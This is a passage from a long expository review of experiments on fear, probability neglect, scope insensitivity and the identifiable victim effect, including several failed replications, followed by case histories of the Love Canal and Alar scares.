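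The replication left out the experiment with induced emotions, so it could not test whether fear and anger cause these differences. Lu and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis of such experiments by Bartholomeyczik and others, which found that induced anger makes people prefer riskier options but found no evidence that fear has an effect. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) reports that angry people also took more risks than frightened ones in a gambling experiment by Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez. Even the effect of anger may not be general. Harvard Gazette's *In touch with our emotions, finally* (2025) describes a computerised gambling game, studied by Lerner and Rebecca Ferrer, in which men benefited from anger.

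The largest of these tests found no effect of fear on risk-taking. An earlier study had reported that financial professionals took fewer risks after imagining a stock market crash than after imagining a boom, and attributed the difference to fear. *On the priming of risk preferences* (Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano, 2019) reports four experiments with 1,939 members of the public. In the first, 294 people imagined a crash or a boom, reported how frightened they were, and decided how much of a notional $200 to invest. They had a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times their investment and a 50% chance of losing it.

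Imagining a crash did not frighten participants much or change how much they invested. Alempaki and colleagues therefore designed stronger prompts for the other three experiments. These also had no systematic effect on risk taking, whether or not they changed people's emotions. In the experiments that changed how good or bad people felt in general, those who felt better took more risk. The stakes were low, with a maximum payment of $5 in the first experiment, and such prompts might still affect risk taking among professional investors.

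Threatening people with real electric shocks produces stronger fear than asking them to imagine a crash. In van Well, O'Doherty and van Winden (2019), *Relief from incidental fear evokes exuberant risk taking*, 30 students learned that one image sometimes came before an uncomfortable shock and another before a harmless touch. They then made 168 choices between a certain €10 and a lottery while one of the two images was on the screen. Relief from the threat made them take more risks. In the model that best fitted their choices, relief raised the value they placed on the money but didn't change how they weighted its probability. Matsumoto and Wilson (2022) induced anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or a neutral state in 307 students, and the neutral group reported the least willingness to take risks. Being emotional in general went with more risk taking, which is hard to reconcile with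 the idea that fear makes people cautious.

These experiments mostly measured people's choices, often about money, so their weak results for fear do not refute a theory about how feelings towards nuclear power affect judgements of it, but they do not supply the missing evidence for that theory either. Information about a technology's risk changes how beneficial people think it is, and information that its benefits are high makes it seem safer. These effects are causal and have been replicated in a large study, but there is much less direct evidence that emotion helps produce them. A better test would measure people's feelings between reading the text and rating the technology again, and would include texts that change feelings without changing what people know.

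## Experiments on probability neglect

The experiments on probability neglect changed the probability of an outcome while keeping the outcome itself the same, which neither the hazard surveys nor the experiments on the affect heuristic did. The outcomes included electric shocks, drug side effects, cancer and, as a pleasant example, a kiss from a film star.

Much of the theory behind these experiments comes from Loewenstein and colleagues, who call their account of fear and mental images the "risk-as-feelings hypothesis". They argue that the vividness of a harm and how soon it might come both affect feelings more than they affect a considered judgement of the risk. In the affect heuristic, feelings serve mainly as a source of information, while Loewenstein and colleagues stress that feelings can drive people to do something they themselves think unwise.

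### Vivid harms and worry

In a 1993 study by Johnson, Hershey and others, people offered to pay more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance against death from "all possible causes". The second policy also covers terrorism, so it cannot be worth less. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people readily picture a terrorist attack, while "all possible causes" brings no frightening image to mind.

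Another explanation is that mentioning terrorism made people think an attack more likely, in which case they would have misjudged the probability rather than neglected it. Sunstein, a legal scholar, concedes in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice. He uses probability neglect to explain why the public demands regulation of very small risks.

An experiment by Shiv and Huber gives better evidence that mental pictures matter. People chose between two products, one with a dull drawback, such as a higher price, and one with a frightening drawback, such as a computer's lack of power protection. Encouraging people to think about their feelings made them give the frightening drawback more weight, but not if the researchers had also told them not to imagine the product in use.

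Weber and Hsee asked people for the highest price they would pay for various risky investments, and how worried they would be while waiting for the result. The prices varied with the probabilities of gain and loss, but reported worry varied much less, and its relationship with probability was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that probability did not affect worry, but it shows that people could take account of probability in their decisions even if their worry did not reflect it. Experiments with real shocks aroused stronger fear, though at least one, by Elliott in 1975, tested only 50% and 100% chances of a shock.

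### Small probabilities without much emotion

People have trouble with small probabilities even when the subject is not especially upsetting. Sunstein cites a study by Kunreuther and others in which people offered about the same amount, on average, to insure against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. Each person considered only one of these risks, but people still have trouble when they can compare. In a 1995 study by Jones-Lee and others, the same people considered different reductions in the risk of a serious road injury. They would pay only 20% more for a reduction of 12 in 100,000 than for one of 4 in 100,000, although the larger reduction prevents three times as many injuries.

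People may also treat a small risk as zero. In one study, researchers put the chance of dying in an accident at 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million, and 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt. Similarly, McClelland and others found that people paid little or nothing to insure against risks below some threshold, but far more than the expected loss for risks above it.

People place extra value on eliminating a risk completely. Viscusi and Magat found that people would pay considerably more to cut the risk of insect spray poisoning from 5 in 10,000 to zero than to cut it from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, although the second change prevents twice as many poisonings.

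None of this requires strong feeling, so to show that emotion causes probability neglect, researchers have to find that people respond less to probability when an outcome is affect-rich than when it is not.

### A kiss, a holiday and an electric shock

In the first experiment in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001), 40 people chose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. When both prizes were certain, 35% preferred the kiss, but 70% did when each prize had only a 1% chance.

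This is surprising because the two prizes always had the same probability. Someone who prefers $50 to the kiss should also prefer a 1% chance of $50 to a 1% chance of the kiss. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological theory of risky choice, makes the same prediction. In that theory, people can distort probabilities, but they distort them equally for every prize. Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that the distortion is greater for affect-rich prizes, so the kiss lost less of its appeal than the money did when both became unlikely.

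In another experiment, students put a value on a chance of getting either a $500 discount on their tuition or a $500 coupon for a dream trip to Paris and Rome. Probability affected the value they gave the coupon less than the value they gave the discount.

The third experiment concerned something unpleasant. People stated how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

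| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The probability rose 99-fold. The payment rose 18-fold for the cash loss but by less than half for the shock.

Different people saw the 1% and 99% chances, so nobody knowingly offered almost the same amount for both. But this was also true of the people facing the cash loss, and their offers were much closer to the expected losses of $0.20 and $19.80. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov raised a more serious objection in 2010. They argued that people can easily multiply $20 by 1% but cannot do the same with a shock, so the difference might come entirely from how the researchers described the outcomes and not from emotion. The participants also only imagined the shock.

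*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), which tested 28 psychological findings, repeated the kiss experiment with 7,218 people and did not reproduce the original result. In the replication, 47% preferred the kiss when the prizes were unlikely and 51% when they were certain, a small difference in the opposite direction. The replication deserves far more weight, because the original result rested on a difference of seven people between groups of 20. It did not repeat the shock experiment, which is more relevant to fear. FORRT's page on *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the 2001 work.

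### Arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein's own experiment concerned arsenic in drinking water, a danger that regulators were dealing with at the time. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from the arsenic. The risk was either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000. Two of the four groups read only that the disease was cancer, and the other two read that it was "very gruesome and intensely painful", eating away at the internal organs. Each student chose an amount from a list ranging from $0 to "$800 or more".

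| Risk eliminated | Plain description: mean (median) | Gruesome description: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71.25 ($25) | $132.95 ($100) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 ($100) | $241.30 ($100) |

Standard theory predicts that people will pay at least ten times as much to remove a risk ten times as large. The average payment across both descriptions only roughly doubled, from $103.57 to $220.73. This supports the finding that people respond too little to differences between small probabilities, but the list of amounts also limited how far payments could rise. A student who chose $100 for the smaller risk could not have chosen $1,000 for the larger one.

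The evidence about emotion is much weaker. Sunstein points out that the average rose by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the gruesome one, but the difference was not statistically significant. In dollars, the two increases were similar, at about $123 and $108. The percentages differ mainly because students who read the gruesome description offered more to begin with. Sunstein also notes that even the plain version described a death from cancer, which is itself upsetting, so the difference in feeling may have been small.

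### Distorted weights or no weights

If people do respond less to the probability of a shock than to the probability of a fine, they may be giving the probability a distorted weight or leaving it out of the decision altogether.

Distorted weighting is the explanation that Rottenstreich and Hsee favoured. In prospect theory, a weighting function w(p) turns a stated probability p into the weight it carries in a choice. One common version, proposed by the economist Drazen Prelec, is:

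w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

When α and β are both 1, the weight equals the probability. As α falls towards 0, the curve flattens in the middle and steepens at the ends, so people respond strongly to a change from impossible to possible or from likely to certain, but weakly to changes in between. The table gives the weights for a mild and a severe distortion, with β = 1.

| Stated probability | Weight when α = 0.8 | Weight when α = 0.3 |
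|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.78 |

With the severe distortion, a risk of 1 in 1,000 gets only about one and a half times the weight of a risk of 1 in 1,000,000.

The minimax rule is an example of outright neglect. Someone who follows it picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probability, and so has no preference between a 1% and a 99% chance of the same shock. Someone with α = 0.3 would still prefer the 1% chance.

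The two explanations suggest different remedies. If people give small probabilities too much weight, drawing less attention to them might help, but if people ignore probabilities, drawing more attention to them might help.

### Side effects matched to money

*The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) tested for probability neglect by giving the same people two matching sets of choices. In the first study, 40 students at the University of Basel imagined that they were ill and could take either of two equally effective drugs. One was certain to cause a side effect, such as fever or memory loss, and the other had none. For each of 12 side effects, the students stated how much more they would pay for the drug without it.

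They then chose between drugs that might cause different side effects, and between lotteries in which they might lose the sums they had named. Take a student who would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. She might have to choose between a 15% chance of fever and a 10% chance of insomnia, and elsewhere between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25. The expected losses are the same in both choices:

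- Fever, or losing 20 francs: 0.15 × 20 = 3.00 francs
- Insomnia, or losing 25 francs: 0.10 × 25 = 2.50 francs

Someone who goes by expected value accepts the risk of insomnia, because its expected loss is smaller, while someone who follows minimax accepts the risk of fever, because fever is the milder outcome. The researchers designed the problems so that the two rules would conflict as often as possible.

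The second study gave 80 students chances of winning hotel extras, such as a sea view or a massage. For pleasant outcomes, the rule that ignores probability is maximax, which means choosing the option with the best possible prize. The third study returned to side effects and recorded what information its 96 students looked at.

| Result | Side effects, first study | Hotel extras | Side effects, third study |
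|---|---|---|---|
| Chose higher expected value, money | 61.0% | 83.9% | 71.7% |
| Chose higher expected value, affect-rich | 49.4% | 70.5% | 56.7% |
| Choices that differed between the two sets | 46.4% | 36.7% | 42.6% |
| Students best described by minimax or maximax, money | 5.0% | 4.4% | 20.8% |
| Students best described by minimax or maximax, affect-rich | 45.0% | 38.8% | 76.0% |

Random choices would produce reversals 50% of the time, so the reversal figures are less dramatic than they look. In the first study, the students' choices between drugs went against expected value about as often as they followed it, so the students may have been choosing more carelessly.

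Pachur and colleagues tested whether carelessness could explain the reversals by looking at problems where minimax and expected value recommended different options. If the reversals were random, about half would go from expected value in the money problem to minimax in the drug problem, and half the other way. In both studies of side effects, 86.4% went from expected value to minimax. For hotel extras, 90.0% went from expected value to maximax. Random carelessness would not produce such a one-sided pattern.

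In the third study, students had to click a box on a screen to see each outcome or probability. In the money problems, they opened outcomes and probabilities about equally often (5.58 and 5.53 times per problem). In the drug problems, they opened outcomes 4.46 times and probabilities 4.00 times. They also moved more often between the same kind of information for the two drugs, and less often between the outcome and probability of one drug, as one would expect if they were comparing side effects directly.

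The clicks support the idea that students paid less attention to probability in the drug problems, but not that they neglected it completely. Probabilities received 47% of the clicks in the drug problems, compared with 50% in the money problems. Students whose choices fitted minimax opened the probability boxes an average of 4.36 times per problem, although the minimax rule does not use probabilities. They may have read the probabilities and then disregarded them, or the rule may describe their choices better than their thinking.

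### Testing the two explanations

To sort students by strategy, Pachur and colleagues compared minimax with a strict expected-value rule, which does not allow for distorted weights. A student with severely distorted weights could therefore have been placed in the minimax group. To check this, the researchers also fitted prospect theory to the pooled choices of all the students in each study, using a score that penalises theories with more adjustable parameters.

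For money, prospect theory did much better than the rules that ignore probability. For side effects, it did about as well as minimax, with scores of 713 and 714 in the first study and 1,411 and 1,410 in the third (lower is better). In the first study, neither did much better than random guessing, which would score 721. For hotel extras, prospect theory did clearly better than maximax (1,247 against 1,310), so there is less reason to think that people ignore the probability of something pleasant.

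The near-ties have a mathematical explanation. Pachur and colleagues used a different weighting formula:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here γ has much the same effect as α, and δ raises or lowers the whole curve. When γ is 0, both powers equal 1 and the weight is δ/(1 + δ) for every probability between 0 and 1. Prospect theory then predicts nearly the same choices as minimax. In both studies of side effects, the best-fitting γ was 0.001, a distortion so extreme that it was almost the same as neglecting probability.

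Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, ran a larger test that could compare the explanations for each student. They gave 82 students 44 matched pairs of drug and money problems instead of 13, and included very small and very large probabilities, where the explanations differ most. The students chose the same option in both versions only 54.7% of the time.

Among students who saw side effects without prices, prospect theory best described 95% when they chose about money, and minimax best described none. When they chose between drugs, minimax best described 31% and prospect theory 29%. Neither explanation described the remaining 40% better than random choice. The share of students who seemed to ignore probability was far below the 76% in the third study by Pachur and colleagues, probably in part because the model compared with minimax was more flexible this time.

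In the average fitted curves for these students, a 1% chance has a weight of about 0.15 in the money problems, and a 99% chance has a weight of about 0.94. In the drug problems, the weights are about 0.54 and 0.96, so a 1% chance of a side effect counted for more than half as much as a 99% chance. The higher curve for the drug problems also suggests that people became more cautious when bodily harm was possible, as well as less sensitive to its probability.

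Suter and colleagues tested a third explanation, in which each choice mixes a calculation of expected value with a feeling that ignores probability. The feeling made up 0.44 of the mix in the drug problems and 0.20 in the money problems. This fits the general idea of risk as feelings, but the mixed model did not describe people's choices better than the competing models, and it left just as many students' choices unexplained.

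They also tested the objection that people cannot multiply a side effect by a percentage. Half of the students saw each side effect with their own price beside it, such as "fever (15 Sfr)". The prices did not detectably change how often students chose the option with the higher expected value or how often they reversed their choices. The objection may still explain some of the earlier results with shocks, where participants saw no such prices.

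A further check avoided comparing drugs with money by comparing more and less upsetting outcomes of the same kind. Sensitivity to probability (γ) was lower for the more upsetting side effects (0.22 versus 0.29) and the more upsetting money losses (0.23 versus 0.42). But the more upsetting losses were also much larger (a median of 200 francs versus 15), so their size may have caused the lower sensitivity.

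*The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes* (Suter, Pachur and colleagues, 2015) is a brain-imaging study that used the same method of matching side effects to money. Suter and colleagues consider its results consistent with the idea that people use different mental processes for choices about side effects and choices about money. But a difference in brain activity could not by itself show that anyone had ignored a probability, since drugs and money differ in many ways besides the feelings they arouse.

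### Doubts about the prices

All of these matched comparisons assume that a side effect is as bad for a student as losing the sum she would pay to avoid it. If that is wrong, a sensible choice can look like neglect. Suppose the student who said she would pay 25 francs to avoid insomnia would find it as bad as losing 35. Her expected loss from a 10% chance of insomnia is then 3.50 francs, more than the 3.00 francs for fever. She minimises her expected loss by choosing the risk of fever, but the researchers would count her choice as evidence for minimax.

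The students said that each of the 12 side effects would upset them more than losing the matching sum. Memory loss, for example, scored 9.50 out of 10, and losing the money scored 7.48. Pachur and colleagues treat this as confirmation that side effects are affect-rich, but it could also mean that the sums were too low. That would be a problem only if students underpriced the worse side effects more than the milder ones, because underpricing them all by the same proportion would not change which drug had the smaller expected loss.

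Pachur and colleagues replaced the prices with ratings of how upset people would be and found much the same division between strategies. In a separate study, Pachur and Galesic asked people for their prices twice and found no sign that unreliable answers had caused the gap. These checks make the prices more credible, but someone can give the same unrealistic price twice. The median student would have paid only 50 francs to avoid memory loss that was sure to happen, and it is hard to believe that anyone actually facing it would pay so little.

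The students didn't take the drugs, and they rated how upset or annoyed an outcome would make them, which is not the same as fear. They might pay more attention to probability if their own health were at stake, or less if they were frightened. Students in Basel are also not representative of the public.

Evidence from real purchases is also hard to interpret. Sunstein notes that car prices vary with the probability of serious harm in an accident, so the market responds to differences that people in surveys often overlook. But a minority of buyers who compare safety records can affect prices, even if most buyers pay no attention to them.

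## Experiments on how feeling responds to the number of victims

Some psychologists have varied the number of victims rather than the probability of harm, and have often found that people's responses changed little with the number. In *Scope insensitivity*, Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015) use the title term for people's weak response to the number at risk in a large catastrophe. Most of the experiments measured sympathy for strangers or donations to them, so they provide only indirect evidence about fear.

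### Feeling and calculation

*Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) explains scope insensitivity by distinguishing two ways of valuing things. Someone who values by calculation thinks about quantity, so saving four pandas is worth roughly four times as much to them as saving one. Someone who values by feeling goes by their reaction to the thought of a panda in danger, which is much the same for one panda as for four. Feeling therefore responds to the change from none to some, but little to further increases. Fear of electric shocks likewise depended mainly on whether a shock was possible. Hsee and Rottenstreich suggest that the same process may contribute to distorted probability weighting.

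*Music, Pandas, and Muggers* reports an experiment in which people who saw photographs of pandas did not give significantly more to help four than to help one. Another experiment compared music books, which are affect-rich, with cash. A difference in monetary value affected people's responses less when the reward was music books, but this gap between the two rewards accounted for only about 2% of the variance. Feldman and Tam repeated the music-book experiment in 2021 and found the same pattern, at about 1% of the variance. FORRT's page on the paper records their replication as mixed overall. These results give some support to the idea that feeling reduces people's sensitivity to quantity, but the effect in the music-book experiment was small.

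Dickert and colleagues express different degrees of sensitivity with variants of one formula. R is the total response, X is the response to a single victim, and N is the number of victims:

R = X × N^b

When b is 1, every victim adds the same amount to the response. When b is between 0 and 1, the response keeps growing, but each extra victim adds less than the one before. When b is 0, the number of victims makes no difference, and when b is negative, the response shrinks as victims are added. Psychic numbing, the weakening of feeling per victim as the number of victims grows, occurs whenever b is below 1, although Dickert and colleagues use the term only for negative values.

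*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) cites a study by Summers and others of how large the death tolls of wars seem to people, which estimated b at 0.32. The table compares that value with three others, including a negative one that is only an illustration.

| Victims | b = 1 | b = 0.32 | b = 0 | b = −0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
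| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 83 | 1 | 0.01 |

With b at 0.32, a war that kills a million people seems only about nine times as large as one that kills a thousand. But this numbing depends heavily on how the casualties are presented. When the researchers gave the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, b rose to 0.99, meaning that perceived size grew almost in proportion to the number of deaths.

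Whether b ought to be 1 is a moral question. Dickert and colleagues consider valuing every life equally one reasonable standard, but they allow that a loss large enough to threaten a whole group could justify a b above 1. The philosopher John Taurek denied that lives can be added up, and would toss a coin between saving one person and saving fifty to give each person the same chance of rescue. A b below 1 makes sense for ordinary goods, since a tenth loaf of bread is worth less to a family than the first. It is harder to defend for people, because the thousandth victim loses as much as the first.

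### The share of lives saved

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 162 students whether a small country should send a water-purification plane to camps for Rwandan refugees. The plane would keep about 1,500 sick people alive each day wherever it went. The students chose to send it 93% of the time when the camp held 11,000 refugees, but only 59% of the time when the camp held 250,000. In the small camps the plane would meet an extra 45% of the sick refugees' need for clean water, and in the large ones an extra 2%. The students seem to have judged the plane partly by the share of the problem it would solve.

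About 17% of the students misunderstood the question and thought the plane would save substantially more lives in the small camps, so the researchers left them out of the analysis. Others may have worried that a little clean water would start a riot in a huge, desperate camp. If so, they should have been especially reluctant to send the plane to large camps that had almost no other aid, but they were not.

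The same experiment varied probability. In half the scenarios, the plane had only a 60% chance of working, which cut the expected number of lives saved by 40%. The average benefit rating, on a scale from 0 to 8, fell only from 5.67 to 5.33. Camp size, which did not affect the number of lives saved, changed the average rating by almost two points, from 6.46 for small camps to 4.54 for large ones.

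In another experiment, 165 students stated the minimum number of lives that a new treatment would have to save each year to deserve a $10 million grant. About two-thirds demanded more lives when the disease killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, with a median of 100. When the students could compare treatments side by side, most ranked them by the number of lives saved, and only about 16% ranked them by the proportion. Comparison evidently makes calculation easier, but people warned about a single catastrophe usually have no other catastrophe to compare it with.

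People can support saving fewer lives more strongly when the number is given as a proportion of those at risk. Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, describes an experiment in which students judged an airport safety measure. Students told that it would save 98% of 150 lives at risk supported it more strongly than those told that it would save 150 lives. Even saving 85% of 150, or about 128 lives, drew more support than saving 150. Slovic's explanation is that 98% is clearly good, while people have no obvious scale on which to judge 150 lives. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, also reports from ten studies with 9,187 participants that the proportion rescued is easy to judge.

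An article published by the British Academy proposes that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across. Most deadly events kill very few people, so an increase from 5 deaths to 50 moves an event past many familiar ones, while an increase from 50,000 to 500,000 moves it past hardly any. If so, people would become numb to large numbers even if they were calm.

### From one child to two

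If b is between 0 and 1, the total response still grows with the number of victims. In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues tested whether it can shrink. They asked 208 Swedish students how much of 70 kronor they would give to Rokia, a seven-year-old girl facing starvation, to Moussa, a nine-year-old boy also facing starvation, or to both together. The students offered an average of 37.7 kronor when they read about one child and 26.3 kronor, or about 13 per child, when they read about two.

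The difference was much smaller with real money. Another 168 students gave an average of 24.5 kronor to one child and 21.5 to two, a difference statistically significant only on a one-sided test. In a further experiment, 107 students saw appeals for one, two or eight children. They gave slightly less to two children than to one (23.4 kronor against 24.9), and activity in the cheek muscle used for smiling fell as the number of children rose.

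Västfjäll and colleagues argue that weaker positive feeling caused the smaller donations. In the first two experiments, statistical analysis linked differences in giving to how good students felt about donating. But in the experiment with real money, the students rated their feelings after deciding what to give, so some may have felt better because they had been generous. These ratings also measured pleasure at helping a child, which is very different from fear.

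Kogut and Ritov measured distress, which is closer to fear. According to Slovic, they asked people in Israel to contribute towards a treatment costing 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000), either for one sick child or for a group of eight. People gave much more for a single child and felt more distress. But when other people had to choose between helping one of the children and helping the remaining seven, 69% chose the seven.

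### Named victims and statistics

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to do more for a particular person than for victims known only as numbers. The standard example is Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell down a well in Texas and received more than $700,000 in donations. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) tested whether people would behave more consistently once they knew about the effect.

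Researchers paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter asking for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Some letters showed a photograph of a girl named Rokia and told her story. Others gave statistics, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics.

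| Average donation | Letter about Rokia | Letter with statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Without the lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| With the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but it did so by halving donations to Rokia. Donations in response to the statistics hardly changed. Another experiment put Rokia's story and the statistics in the same letter. People gave an average of $1.43, compared with $2.38 for her story alone and $1.14 for the statistics alone.

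In the last experiment, the researchers did not mention the effect. Before reading the appeal, 165 people either solved short arithmetic problems or described their feelings about words such as "baby". Those who had done arithmetic gave Rokia $1.19, and those who had described feelings gave her $2.34. When the appeal gave statistics instead, both groups gave about $1.50. Small and colleagues conclude that analytic thinking weakens sympathy for one person without creating any for the many. Everyone did one of the two tasks, so this experiment alone cannot show whether arithmetic lowered giving or thinking about feelings raised it. In the other experiments, people who read Rokia's story without doing a task first gave $2.38 and $2.83, which suggests that arithmetic lowered giving.

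The evidence that sympathy caused these differences is weaker. In the first experiment, participants also rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt. These ratings did not differ significantly between people who read Rokia's story and people who read the statistics, although they correlated more closely with donations among people who read her story without the lesson.

People may give more to a victim who has already been chosen, even if they know nothing about that person. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) let students share $10 with someone who had lost the same amount. Students gave $3.42 if they had already drawn the other person's number and $2.12 if they were about to draw it, although the number revealed nothing about the person. In a charity appeal, people gave $2.93 to help house a family that the charity "has already decided" on,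 and $2.33 when it had yet to choose from the same list. This could matter for warnings about future harm, because nobody knows yet who the victims will be.

### Failed replications

Later evidence is much less favourable to the identifiable victim effect. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), which looks for the same effect in language models, gives the meta-analysis's average as d = 0.10 for a single identified victim and close to zero for identified groups. Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. In Small and colleagues' experiment with the lesson, donations had a standard deviation of about $2, so a d of 0.10 would be a difference of about 20 cents. They found a difference of $1.66.

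An experiment would need roughly 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, but the groups in that experiment had only about 30. Small experiments can produce a significant result only when the measured difference happens to be large, so if journals mostly publish significant results, the published average will be too high. According to a signed peer review by Feldman, the three studies in the meta-analysis with the most statistical power found almost no effect. He also reports that a reanalysis he did with colleagues found moderate evidence of publication bias and strong evidence that the effect was absent.

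*Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) contains both the reanalysis and a preregistered replication of the 2007 work. Whether the victim was identifiable accounted for 0.0% of the variance in donations, with an upper limit of 0.3%, and FORRT records the replication as failed. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment by Kogut and Ritov, this time with 2,003 Americans. They found no evidence that people were more willing to contribute to an identified child than to an unidentified one.

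Raiyan points out that donations in the replication by Maier and colleagues were hypothetical, whereas participants in the original study gave away real money. This might explain the different results, but the study of Rokia and Moussa found a larger gap with hypothetical money than with real money. At best, the identifiable victim effect seems to be very small on average. The finding about analytic thinking is also in doubt, because analytic thinking can't reduce the extra sympathy for Rokia if her story doesn't produce any. These failures to replicate do not directly affect the results about refugee camps and war deaths, which did not depend on naming anyone.

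### Small vivid risks and vast abstract ones

If feeling responds weakly to both probability and the number of victims, the same person can fear one danger far too much and another far too little. Suppose someone's fear is proportionate to the danger of a roofing job with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one worker. Suppose also, as an extreme case, that this person's fear does not depend on probability and grows with deaths at the rate Summers and others found for wars (b = 0.32).

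| Risk | Expected deaths | Expected deaths relative to the roofing job | Fear relative to the roofing job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roofing job: 1 in 1,000 chance of 1 death | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| Local accident: 1 in 1,000,000 chance of 10 deaths | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 2.1 |
| Global catastrophe: 1 in 1,000 chance of 100 million deaths | 100,000 | 100 million | 363 |

Relative to expected deaths, fear of the local accident is about 200 times too strong, and fear of the global catastrophe is about 275,000 times too weak. A vivid film about the accident would widen the gap. The exact figures mean little, because b comes from judgements about wars and nobody could feel fear 100 million times as strong as a nervous roofer's. But the example shows why making people more or less fearful in general would not solve the problem, since either change would correct one error and worsen the other.

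There are also reasons to doubt that fear of a vast catastrophe must be too weak. The people in these experiments were thinking about strangers, whereas someone who hears that a pandemic might kill 100 million people may worry about being one of them. Human extinction, the worst outcome people fear from AI, would kill 100% of those at risk, and proportions near 100% seem to evoke the most feeling. Whether extinction frightens people may depend more on whether they can picture it happening than on the billions of deaths.

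Slovic's own concern is genocide. He thinks images and personal stories can restore some of the feeling that statistics fail to arouse, but he does not trust feeling to produce an adequate response to mass murder. He argues for laws and institutions that would require governments to act on a reasoned view of their obligations, even if the public feels little.

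## Real scares and the dispute over whether the public is mistaken

In most experiments on probability neglect, participants had little at stake. Public scares show how people behave when they fear for their homes and children. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe several American scares that they consider largely baseless, including those over Love Canal and Alar, a chemical used on apples.

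### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for $1. A school and more than 200 houses were later built in the area. After years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed in 1976. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements, but the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in 1978 that these levels were not threatening.

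Local newspapers carried frightening stories, and a resident, Lois Gibbs, organised protests. In August 1978 the state health commissioner called Love Canal a "great and imminent peril" and told people to stay out of their basements. The state agreed to move 239 families. In 1980, after newspapers reported chromosomal abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents, President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites, and by 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to the work.

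Kuran and Sunstein wrote in 1999 that nobody had proved the waste ever posed a significant risk. Scientists had rejected the chromosome study, and the EPA had found no evidence of contamination in 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater. State researchers had found no abnormal health trends among residents, but Kuran and Sunstein took this last point from a booklet on "unfounded health scares", which is not a neutral source.

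Sunstein treats the episode as an example of probability neglect, because residents stayed alarmed after studies showed little evidence of harm. One woman with three sick children began to cry over a sheet of figures and asked whether she was going to die. But the health department had not explained what the figures meant. That August, the state's health commissioner described the danger as great and imminent. When he proposed moving only pregnant women and children under two, other residents concluded, not unreasonably, that they must be in danger too. If the residents thought harm was likely, they were responding to probability, even if they had misjudged it.

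### Alar

Growers sprayed Alar on apples to keep them on the tree longer. In early 1989, its manufacturer was halfway through a two-year study of rats and mice. Moderate amounts of Alar had not changed the number of tumours, but high doses of UDMH, a carcinogen that makes up about 1% of Alar, had increased it. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, used these results to estimate how many preschool children would develop cancer. The television programme *60 Minutes* publicised the estimate in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones.

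The EPA's estimates were far lower. The last column below applies each estimate to the roughly 20 to 26 million exposed children implied by the NRDC's figures.

| Estimate | Chance of cancer for an exposed child | Implied number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| NRDC | 1 in 4,200 | 4,700–6,200 |
| EPA, during the scare | 1 in 111,000 | 180–235 |
| EPA, later | 1 in 250,000 | 80–105 |

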